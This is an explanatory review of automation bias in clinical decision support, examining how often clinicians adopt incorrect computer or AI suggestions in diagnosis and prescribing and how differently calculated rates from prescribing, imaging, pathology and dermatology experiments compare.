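# How often clinicians adopt incorrect computer suggestions in diagnosis and prescribing

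## What counts as adopting a wrong suggestion, and how the rate is calculated

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians a reading, a suggestion or a warning while they are deciding what is wrong with a patient or what to prescribe. It marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, prints an interpretation on an electrocardiogram (the trace of the heart's electrical activity), proposes a label for a skin lesion, or raises an alert when a doctor orders a drug that could harm the patient. Some of this output is wrong. Clinicians catch some of the mistakes and adopt others, and since the 1990s researchers have run experiments to measure how often they adopt them. The published rates run from about 5% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers calculate the rate. They divide by different sets of cases and compare with different groups, so clinicians who behave identically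 in two experiments can have very different rates.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where categories 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 mean suspicious or malignant. Each image was shown with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees a benign mass with a suggested category of 4 and enters 4. Her answer alone is not enough to tell whether she adopted the error, because she might have entered 4 without the suggestion.

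### Automation bias, commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. The term comes from research on pilots. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. The opposite failing is to reject the computer's information even when it would have helped, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement of five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

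Researchers cannot observe automation bias directly, so they infer it from the errors they count, and that inference can be wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments outside medicine in which people accepted wrong output after looking at all the information they needed to refute it. A wrong answer that matches wrong advice therefore does not prove that the clinician failed to check.

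A clinician makes a commission error by acting on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error by missing a problem that the computer failed to flag. In breast imaging, a radiologist makes a commission error by calling a woman back for tests because the software marked normal tissue (a false positive), and an omission error by passing over a tumour that the software left unmarked (a false negative). In prescribing, a false positive is an alert against a safe drug, which leads the doctor to withhold it, and a false negative is a missing alert when the doctor orders a drug that the patient should not have. In Lyell and colleagues' simulated prescribing system, each scenario contained one dangerous order, for which the faulty version of the software gave no warning, and one safe order, for which it raised a false alert.

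Errors of omission and commission are harder to separate when software labels every case. If it labels a mammogram "benign" when the image shows cancer, the label is a false negative, but a radiologist who enters it is also acting on a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis, classifies following false-negative advice as an omission error, so a missed cancer counts the same whether the software gave no advice or wrongly labelled the case benign.

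### One example and three denominators

Suppose a clinician judges 100 cases with a computer's help, and the advice is wrong in 20 of them. Without help, she would have been right in 15 of those 20. After seeing the advice, she keeps her right answer in 9 of the 15 and switches to the computer's wrong answer in the other 6. The 5 cases she would have got wrong anyway stay wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
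|---|---|---|
| Switching rate, all cases | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Switching rate, wrong-advice cases | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Switching rate, wrong-advice cases that began right | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| Error rate after wrong advice | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Unaided error rate, same 20 cases | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Excess error | 55% minus 25% | 30 points |

The switching rate is the share of cases in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice, and the example gives three correct values for it. A headline writer could report that the same clinician was misled 6% of the time or wrong 55% of the time. The 55% includes the 5 errors she would have made without a computer, so it must be reported with her unaided error rate. Subtracting the unaided rate from the 55% gives the excess error.

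Real studies show the same spread. Goddard asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 written scenarios each, 520 answers in all, and gave them wrong advice in 156. The doctors changed a right prescription to a wrong one 27 times. Her headline rate is 5.2% (27 of 520), but elsewhere she divides by the 156 and gets 17.3%. If the doctors' first answers were right as often in those 156 cases as they were overall (50.4%), about 79 of the cases began right, and the rate among those would be roughly 34%. Goddard describes the 17.3% as the share of incorrect advice that the doctors followed, but it counts only switches from right to wrong and leaves out doctors who had already written the wrong drug and kept it.

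Dividing by all cases has statistical advantages. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper that collects and compares measures of this kind, argues that rates on a restricted base are harder to interpret and rest on fewer cases, which usually widens their margins of error. In the example, one more switch would raise the 40% to 47%. An all-cases rate also makes it easier to weigh harm against benefit. Goddard could compare her 5.2% with the 13.1% of cases in which doctors went from wrong to right, and report a net gain of about 8 points. But an all-cases rate depends on how many wrong suggestions the experimenter chose to include. If the imaginary clinician had received 40 wrong suggestions in her 100 cases and responded to them exactly as before, her rate would have been 12% instead of 6%. A rate meant to show what happens when a suggestion is wrong therefore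 has to be based on the cases in which it was wrong.

Some researchers count every answer that matches the incorrect suggestion, whether or not the clinician switched to it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee radiologists read breast images, scores automation bias this way. In the example, where each case has only two possible answers, this rule gives 11 of 20, or 55%, because the 5 answers that were wrong from the start also match the advice. Campagner and colleagues argue that measures which ignore the clinician's first answer show agreement but cannot show influence, since the clinician may have reached the same answer before seeing the computer's output. The objection is sound, but it is weaker when researchers also measure how often unaided readers give the same wrong answer.

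When more than two answers are possible, a clinician can also give a wrong answer that differs from the computer's wrong suggestion. For example, a radiologist who enters category 3 when the correct category is 2 and the computer suggested 5 has made an error but has not adopted the suggestion.

### Recording the first answer, or leaving it out

Researchers can tell that a clinician switched answers only if they recorded an answer before showing the advice. In a before-and-after design, the clinician commits to an answer, sees the advice, and answers again. In Goddard's study, doctors read a scenario, typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. The simulator then displayed its recommendation, and they could change the prescription. The two answers can both be right, both be wrong, change from wrong to right, or change from right to wrong. Goddard regards changes from right to wrong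 as the clearest measure of automation bias.

Not every switch is caused by the computer's advice, because a second attempt also gives people more time to think and to recall something relevant. To limit this "second look" effect, Goddard stopped her doctors from rereading the scenario once the advice was on the screen. This made the test somewhat less realistic, since a doctor in a surgery can always look back at the notes. She also concedes that some doctors may have switched because they were uncertain. The doctors' average confidence, on a six-point scale, was 3.76 in the answers they went on to change and 4.5 in the ones they kept. Asking people why they changed their answers helps a little to separate these causes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who altered a mammogram category after seeing AI output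 said that sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes they simply trusted it more than their first judgement.

Committing to an answer first may itself change how clinicians respond to the computer. Automation bias means using the computer's output in place of an independent look at the case, but a before-and-after experiment makes every clinician take that look first. People may also defend an answer they have recorded. Campagner and colleagues call it self-anchoring when a clinician keeps a wrong first answer although the computer's answer is right. In the magnetic resonance readings they analysed, the odds of this were about seven times the odds of switching to the right answer. The cause could be attachment to the first answer or ordinary distrust of the software. Either would tend to lower the switching rate, and clinicians who see the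 computer's reading before forming a view might follow it more often than these experiments suggest. The design is also poorly suited to measuring omission errors, because a clinician who has already searched the image and answered has little reason to change her answer when the computer fails to mark something.

In a parallel design, clinicians don't have to give an answer before seeing the computer's suggestion. Aided and unaided answers come from separate groups of clinicians, or from the same clinicians in separate sessions. Lyell and colleagues used a similar design, in which 120 medical students in their final two years each worked through nine prescribing scenarios. Each student had no decision support for three scenarios, correct support for three and incorrect support for three, and the researchers randomly assigned scenarios to these conditions. Students saw an alert, or didn't,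 as they entered an order, as they would in a hospital.

A parallel design does not show individual switches. Some of the wrong answers in the incorrect-support condition come from students who would have erred anyway, and the data cannot identify which. The design measures only the excess error, which is a net figure. In the 100-case example, the excess error equals the switches (6 of 20, or 30 points) only because the clinician corrected none of her 5 wrong answers. If the odd-looking advice had made her think again in 2 of those 5 cases and get them right, her error rate after wrong advice would have been 9 of 20, or 45%, and the excess error 20 points, although she would still have given up 6 right answers. A small excess error can therefore hide a fair amount of switching in both directions.

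### Compared with what

A claim that wrong advice raised errors needs a comparison, and studies use three: clinicians without advice, clinicians with correct advice, and the same clinician's answer before the advice. The choice can greatly change the size of the measured effect. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students missed the dangerous order in 49.1% of scenarios without decision support, 8.3% with correct support and 77.8% with incorrect support. Incorrect support therefore raised the miss rate by 28.7 percentage points compared with no support, and by 69.5 points compared with correct support. The second figure is larger because it includes the 40.8 points by which correct support reduced misses.

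The 28.7-point gap measures the harm of having a faulty system rather than none, and the 69.5-point gap measures the effect of a usually reliable system failing on a particular patient. Lyell and colleagues write of "28.7% more" missed errors, meaning percentage points, but a reader could easily take this as the relative increase, which was 58%.

In the mammogram experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly in one condition and 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* specifies that the figure of roughly 80% is accuracy under correct advice. The 60-point difference therefore does not measure how far wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from the readers' unaided level. If those readers had rated 60% of mammograms correctly on their own, for example, the excess error would be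 40 points.

Comparing a clinician's final answer with their own earlier answer keeps the person and case the same, but it also brings in the effects of taking a second look and of having committed to an answer. A group that receives no advice avoids both effects and is needed to measure the unaided error rate. Goddard used this comparison when pooling four studies, and found a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of the field, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found large discrepancies in how researchers report automation bias, and few studies that tested it statistically against a control condition.

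### Test sets and real caseloads

Imaging studies often report sensitivity and specificity instead of error rates. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases a reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy cases the reader correctly clears. Omission errors lower sensitivity and commission errors lower specificity. A single accuracy figure combines the two, so a gain in one can mask a loss in the other.

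Most experiments also use an enriched test set, which contains far more disease or far more computer errors than clinicians see in practice. Researchers need enrichment because a radiologist reading an ordinary screening list would take days to see enough cancers. Enrichment may affect readers' judgments as well as the calculated rate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a higher share of cancers subconsciously shifts the point at which a radiologist calls an image suspicious.

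Wrong advice is also concentrated in these experiments. Goddard made 30% of her recommendations incorrect, and the mammogram experiment had the same proportion in its last 40 images. If the advice in the 100-case example were wrong in 2% of cases instead of 20%, and the clinician still yielded to 30% of it, she would switch to a wrong answer in 0.6% of all cases. It is doubtful, though, that she would yield at the same rate. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which people became worse at catching the failures of highly accurate automation. An experiment with a lot of wrong advice may therefore overstate how many patients these switches affect, yet understate how readily a clinician accepts a rare wrong suggestion from a system that is nearly always right.

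## Diagnosis and prescribing experiments that record answers before and after advice

An often-quoted switching rate of 6% comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), which reports an experiment that ran from 1995 to 1998. The participants were 216 internal medicine faculty, senior residents and fourth-year medical students at three American academic medical centres. Each evaluated 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or Quick Medical Reference (QMR), and then wrote a second list. A list counted as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on it.

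The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 pairs of lists. The correct diagnosis appeared on 764 of the first lists (39.5%) and 879 of the second (45.4%). Participants added it in 232 cases and dropped it in 117. Those 117 cases are 6.0% of all pairs and 15.3% of the 764 pairs in which the first list included the correct diagnosis.

Friedman and colleagues called the 117 losses "negative consultations". The count does not establish that clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in these cases, though later writers have treated them that way. Physicians typed findings into ILIAD or QMR, which returned a ranked list drawn from the hundreds of diseases in its database. The correct diagnosis could be first on that list, far down it, or missing. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, point out that the programs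 may have misled the participants, but participants may also have overlooked or misunderstood accurate output.

To look into this, Berner and colleagues saved the last QMR screen that each of 70 residents viewed in four difficult cases, which gave 272 usable cases. Changes in the residents' diagnoses were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen, so misleading output probably explains some of the 117 losses in the earlier experiment. Residents who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were also more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, so poor output went disproportionately to residents who did not have it. The same pattern would lower the rate of switching from right to wrong diagnoses with any program whose output depends on what the user enters, however readily users followed wrong advice.

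### When the researcher writes the wrong advice

Goddard avoided this problem by scripting the advice. Each of her 26 general practitioners saw correct advice in 14 of 20 prescribing scenarios and wrong advice in 6, and she randomised which scenarios came with wrong advice. The doctors prescribed correctly in 262 of 520 answers (50.4%) before the advice and in 303 (58.3%) after it. They changed 27 answers from right to wrong and 68 from wrong to right, while 235 stayed right and 190 stayed wrong.

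The switching rates for wrong-advice cases, 17.3% of all 156 and about 34% of those that began right, both depend on Goddard's assumption that all 27 switches from a right to a wrong answer were responses to wrong advice. She sorts the 520 answers by whether they were right before and after advice, but not by whether the advice was right. If some doctors abandoned a right answer after seeing correct advice, both rates are too high.

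The 34% also depends on the estimate that the first answer was right in 79 of the 156 cases. Random assignment makes this estimate reasonable, but the actual number could by chance have been from about 68 to 89, which would put the rate between roughly 30% and 40%.

On the same assumptions, the doctor's first prescription was wrong in 77 of the 156 cases, an unaided error rate of 49%. If wrong advice never prompted a doctor to correct one of these errors, the error rate after wrong advice was 104 of 156, or 67%, an excess of about 17 points. Doctors had already written most of these 104 wrong prescriptions before they saw the advice.

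Scoring adds some uncertainty because the doctors typed their prescriptions freely and Goddard had to decide which were acceptable. When three experts marked a random sample of 20 answers, agreement was 85%. Her treatment of missing doses is more of a concern. If a doctor's first answer left out the dose, she marked it right if the doctor then adopted a wrong dose from the advice, and wrong if the doctor then added the correct dose. This rule would tend to increase the number of switches in both directions.

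Fifteen of the 26 doctors changed at least one right answer to a wrong one. Doctors with fewer years of experience changed more answers overall, but neither inexperience nor trust in the simulator had a statistically significant link with changing right answers to wrong ones. Four doctors said afterwards that they had found the simulator unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four answers, and two of them had abandoned right ones. The doctors were a small group of volunteers. A mailing company had sent the invitation to 3,005 general practitioners, of whom 119 opened it and 23 clicked through to the study.

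### A real AI system and a two-week gap

Pathologists have produced a rate close to Goddard's in a very different task. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The percentage matters because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

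Each participant judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an estimate from a working AI system on the screen. The researchers did not script the system's errors. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments (6.8%), a participant who had first been on the correct side of the 25% cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 (5.2%), a participant who had first been on the wrong side followed the AI to the correct one.

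Participants therefore lost more right answers than they gained by following the AI across the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues nonetheless conclude that AI support improved performance, because they measure performance by the average distance from the true percentage. That distance fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit. Both results can hold because many estimates can move slightly closer to the true percentage while a few cross the one threshold that affects treatment.

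The researchers describe their 7% as consistent with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues reported in their review. The agreement means less than it seems to, because all of these rates are shares of every case and so depend on how often the system was wrong, which Goddard notes the reviewed papers did not state. In the pathology study, if the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for 5 of the 20 images, participants faced 140 wrong predictions and switched in 27% of them. If it was wrong for 10 images, they switched in 14%.

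The two-week gap made participants less likely to remember their first answers and defend them, but their answers could also differ for reasons other than the advice. Pathologists vary a good deal in estimating tumour content, and someone who says 22% one day may say 28% a fortnight later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so the data cannot show how many of the 38 switches would have happened anyway.

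Half of the assessments in each round ran against a ten-second countdown. Participants made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. Their wrong final answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. The evidence for this is weak, because with 19 cases on each side and standard deviations of about 21 and 17 points, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that time pressure made participants rely on the AI more in general. Across all aided assessments, a measure of reliance that runs from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure) rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, a statistically significant difference.

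Switch counts leave out wrong advice that agrees with a wrong first answer, though such advice can still do harm by removing a reason to look again. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, calls this false confirmation. It found that participants whose first estimates were wrong aligned more closely with the AI when its prediction resembled those estimates. Agreement from the AI also tended to raise participants' confidence. The paper cites an experiment by Rosenbacke on the risk of recurring ear infections, in which almost no physician revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

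### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested whether experience protects against wrong advice. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a pool of 21. They first decided whether each image showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its yes-or-no verdict on the whole examination, with a confidence percentage. The researchers deliberately used a system that performed poorly on clinical images, and its verdict was wrong in 9 of the 21 examinations.

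| Group | AI verdict | Accuracy before AI | After heatmap | After verdict | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |
| Students | Correct | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
| Qualified | Correct | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |

The qualified radiographers gained about as much from correct advice as the students did but lost less than half as much to wrong advice. They also reported changing their minds less often after the verdict, in 19.3% of responses compared with 32.7% for students.

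These are net changes, so they show only the minimum number of right answers that were changed to wrong ones. If no student corrected a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice, the 9.6-point fall means that students gave up about 16% of their right answers. The figure for qualified staff is 6%. If anyone did correct a wrong answer, the share of right answers lost was higher.

The comparison between the groups is suggestive at best. Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between students and qualified staff, and the significant changes they report after AI feedback are for examinations where the AI was correct and for those that showed an abnormality. Participants first answered image by image but responded to the AI's verdict once per examination, so the fall in students' accuracy after wrong advice is calculated from 146 decisions before the advice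 and 53 after it. Pooling the raw counts makes that fall about 6 points instead of 9.6. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may partly explain the low unaided accuracy.

The system was wrong in 43% of examinations, which also gave participants good reason to become suspicious of it. During the study, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. People who use a more reliable system for months would have less reason to distrust it.

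### Telling good advice from bad

Goddard's doctors seem to have had little ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. This matters because a high switching rate would do little harm if clinicians switched mainly when the advice was right. Assume again that corrections followed correct advice, that harmful switches followed wrong advice, and that the doctors' first answers were right equally often in both kinds of case. The doctors then replaced a wrong answer with a correct suggestion about 38% of the time, and a right answer with a wrong suggestion about 34% of the time. Goddard reached a similar conclusion from the 95 switches that changed whether a prescription was right. Of these, 71.6% were improvements, which is close to what she would expect by chance when 70% of the advice is correct.

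On this reading, the 8-point net gain came almost entirely from the advice being right more often than wrong. If the doctors kept switching at the same rates, the gain would disappear once slightly more than half of the advice was wrong.

Clinicians were much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice in an experiment on middle ear disease. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 diagnoses that residents and professors made from images of the ear, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those, or 79.2%. Of the 395 adopted diagnoses, 379 were correct, so the high adoption rate does not indicate a high rate of automation bias. Professors adopted 65.8% of conflicting recommendations, compared with 84.0% for senior residents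 and 79.7% for junior residents.

The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis after wrong advice. They did so in 13 cases. In another 33, they rejected the AI's diagnosis and finished right. At most 5 of those 33 can have begun wrong, because clinicians corrected a wrong first diagnosis 384 times in all, and 379 of those corrections came from adopting the AI's answer. They therefore kept a right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in 28 to 33 cases. Adding the 13 cases in which they abandoned it gives a total of 41 to 46, so clinicians who were right at first switched after wrong advice 28% to 32% of the time. By similar arithmetic, they accepted at least 84% of the correct suggestions that contradicted a wrong first answer.

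The ear specialists and trainees gave up right answers about as often as the general practitioners in Goddard's study did, but they accepted correct advice more than twice as often. One possible reason is that clinicians can look at an ear image again and check whether the suggested diagnosis fits. Goddard suggests that people may struggle to tell good advice from bad when they see only the advice.

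The table compares the experiments that counted switches in both directions. A dash marks a rate that the counts given above do not yield.

| Study | Right to wrong, all answers | Wrong to right, all answers | Right to wrong, where advice was wrong and the first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 117 of 1,935 (6.0%) | 232 (12.0%) | — |
| Goddard | 27 of 520 (5.2%) | 68 (13.1%) | About 34%, on two assumptions |
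| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 of 560 (6.8%) | 29 (5.2%) | — |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis* | 46 of 1,300 (3.5%) | 384 (29.5%) | 28% to 32% |

In the ear study, 33 of the 46 harmful switches happened when the clinician's first diagnosis was right and the AI agreed with it, so wrong advice cannot explain them. Clinicians dropped a right answer in about 4% of the 801 cases where they and the AI initially agreed, presumably through second thoughts or inconsistency. If Goddard's doctors did so at the same rate, about 7 of her 27 harmful switches followed correct advice, and her rate of harmful switches among wrong-advice cases that began right would fall from 34% to about 25%. Raw counts of right-to-wrong changes, such as the one behind the 6% from the 1990s, probably also include some switches that followed correct advice.

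Clinicians can also err by rejecting correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners judged endoscopy cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported.

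If that 16% is a share of all 1,034 decisions, as the study's other percentages are, it represents about 165 errors. Another 100 or so errors followed the roughly 155 incorrect suggestions. The error rate after incorrect advice would then be near 64%, including mistakes the examiners would have made alone. Examiners still made more errors in total by disregarding correct advice, because the AI was right much more often than wrong.

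### Whether a recorded first answer lowers the rate

Committing to an answer first may make clinicians less willing to switch, and this objection applies to all of these rates. Berner and colleagues concluded that their residents were strongly anchored by the diagnoses they had made before using QMR, which gives the objection some support. But the study had no comparison group that saw QMR's output before forming a view, so the residents may instead have trusted their own reading of a hard case.

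The objection also matters less for programs like QMR. A physician has to pick out the findings before QMR can suggest anything, so she probably has a first opinion whether or not a researcher records it. The objection matters more when the output arrives with the case, as with a marked image or a prescribing alert.

Stating an answer first does not seem to make clinicians very reluctant to change it. In Goddard's study, 24 of the 26 doctors changed at least one prescription, and clinicians in the ear study switched to the AI's answer in about four-fifths of their disagreements with it. There could still be some reluctance, particularly when clinicians feel confident in their answer.

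The pathology experiment offers a rough check on whether people revise an answer less when they have only just given it, because participants saw the AI's estimate two weeks after giving their own. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the participant's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Ignoring the model's constant term, someone who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%. The researchers compare this with a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk, who moved on average 54% of the way from their first estimate towards the AI's. Studies of this type usually ask for the revision in the same sitting. If that made people revise less, the general practitioners should have moved less than the pathologists, but they moved slightly more.

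This is weak evidence because the tasks and measures differ. The weight of 0.44 probably also overstates the AI's influence. The participant and the AI judge the same image, so the participant's second estimate would tend to be somewhat similar to the AI's estimate even if the participant never saw that estimate.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares consultations in which physicians saw an AI's suggestions before giving any diagnosis with consultations in which the AI generated suggestions that they couldn't see. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they saw its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they didn't. Most of the apparent adoption therefore consisted of errors that physicians would have made without seeing the suggestion.

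The difference is 16.5 points, close to the 17.3% of wrong-advice cases in which Goddard's doctors switched after committing to an answer. If commitment greatly suppressed switching, the doctors who saw the advice first should have shown a much larger effect. But the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09), and by a simple calculation the plausible range is about −3 to +36 points. The true effect of seeing advice first could therefore be twice Goddard's figure, or zero.

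The anchoring objection is therefore plausible but unproven, and the second-look effect shifts the rate in the opposite direction. Studies of skin lesions often use the same design, so their rates are uncertain for the same reason. A trial could settle the question only by randomising clinicians to see identical wrong advice either before or after they answer.

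## Skin-lesion experiments with wrong computer classifications

In a typical skin-lesion experiment, a clinician diagnoses a lesion from a photograph or from a magnified image taken through a handheld lens called a dermatoscope. The choice may be as simple as benign or malignant. The clinician then sees a computer's classification, either as a label or as probabilities, and can revise the first answer. Some researchers produce wrong advice by reversing the computer's answer for a few images, while others pick images that a working classifier got wrong.

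For *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The researchers compared several forms of advice, including a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. Participants did better with the probabilities for each diagnosis than with the similar images. Those probabilities raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, according to the trade publication HealthExec, and the least experienced participants changed their first diagnosis most often.

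Tschandl and colleagues also tested deliberately faulty computer output, which misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. This finding does not establish how often experts follow wrong advice.

### Dermatologists who mostly kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, provide the counts needed to work out how often dermatologists adopted incorrect AI ratings. They recruited 223 dermatologists, mostly through a single email to members of a German professional association. The participants had worked in dermatology for about 15 years on average. Each rated 24 images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). An AI rating then appeared on a second slider beside the first, and the dermatologist could adjust the original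 answer.

The simulated AI rated 19 images on the correct side of the scale and 5 on the wrong side, always 15 to 25 points from the nearer end. The researchers told participants that it was about 80% accurate, but not which ratings were wrong. They counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so a rating of 50 always counted as wrong.

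| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 became wrong (14.4%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 became right (0.5%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 1,384 | 139 became right (10.0%) |
| Right | Correct | 2,853 | 6 became wrong (0.2%) |

The 82 harmful switches were 1.5% of all 5,352 answers, 7.4% of the 1,115 answers with wrong advice, and 14.4% of the answers with wrong advice that were initially correct. The last figure is about half the rate in the ear study and less than half the estimate for Goddard's general practitioners. Across all answers with wrong advice, the error rate rose from 49.0% before the advice to 56.1% after it, an excess error of 7.1 percentage points.

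Second thoughts explain very few of these switches. When the AI agreed with a correct first answer, the dermatologists changed that answer only 0.2% of the time, compared with about 4% in the ear study. But the scoring rule probably inflates the 14.4% slightly, because a dermatologist who changed a benign lesion's rating from 35 to 45 was counted as losing a correct answer without having called the lesion malignant.

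Küper and colleagues report that participants relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. They measured reliance as the distance a participant moved towards the AI's rating, divided by the distance between that rating and the participant's first answer. Someone who began at 30, saw an AI rating of 80 and moved to 35 would score 0.1. The average score was about 0.1 for both kinds of advice, and the difference was statistically significant but very small.

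The order is reversed if we count answers that changed between right and wrong. Dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice, but corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers after correct advice. The scoring rule may explain this too, because a right answer becomes wrong as soon as it enters the middle of the scale, while an answer on the wrong side has to cross the whole middle band to become right. Either way, the dermatologists showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose 3.1 points on images with correct advice and fell 7.1 points on images with wrong advice. If those rates held, the AI would stop improving overall accuracy once about 31% of its advice was wrong.

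After seeing the advice, dermatologists made errors in 56.1% of wrong-advice cases and 29.5% of correct-advice cases, a gap of 26.5 points. But 16.3 points of that gap existed before they saw any advice, so the advice can't explain most of it. Küper and colleagues chose the five misclassified images at random, and those images were harder than the rest. The 14.4% rate is based on only these five lesions, and another five might have given a noticeably different rate.

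Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were somewhat more likely to abandon a right answer, and those with longer experience were somewhat less likely to. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 21% of the variation in how well participants held on to right answers, but their test statistic implies about 4%. The 21% appears to be the correlation before squaring. Experience did not noticeably change the overall benefit of the AI. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among those with more.

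Dermatologists were easier to persuade in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, an experiment with 94 images, where they switched to the classifier's correct answer in 46% of the cases they had got wrong. The two experiments had much closer results when the dermatologist and the classifier made the same mistake. Dermatologists then kept the wrong answer 99% of the time in the 94-image experiment and 99.5% of the time in Küper's. A switching rate does not include these false confirmations, which made up 543 of the 625 errors that followed wrong advice in Küper's experiment.

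### Adding a language model's explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong label more persuasive, in an experiment with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's university department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

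The laypeople each classified 12 photographs as either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevus, an ordinary mole. The researchers chose 10 images that a working classifier had labeled correctly and 2 that it had labeled incorrectly. Participants saw the classifier's output in one of four forms: the label with a confidence figure, a heatmap, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes images and text.

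Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and instructed it only to list reasons for that diagnosis. For example, when the classifier mistook an irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy, correct label | Change in accuracy, wrong label |
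|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

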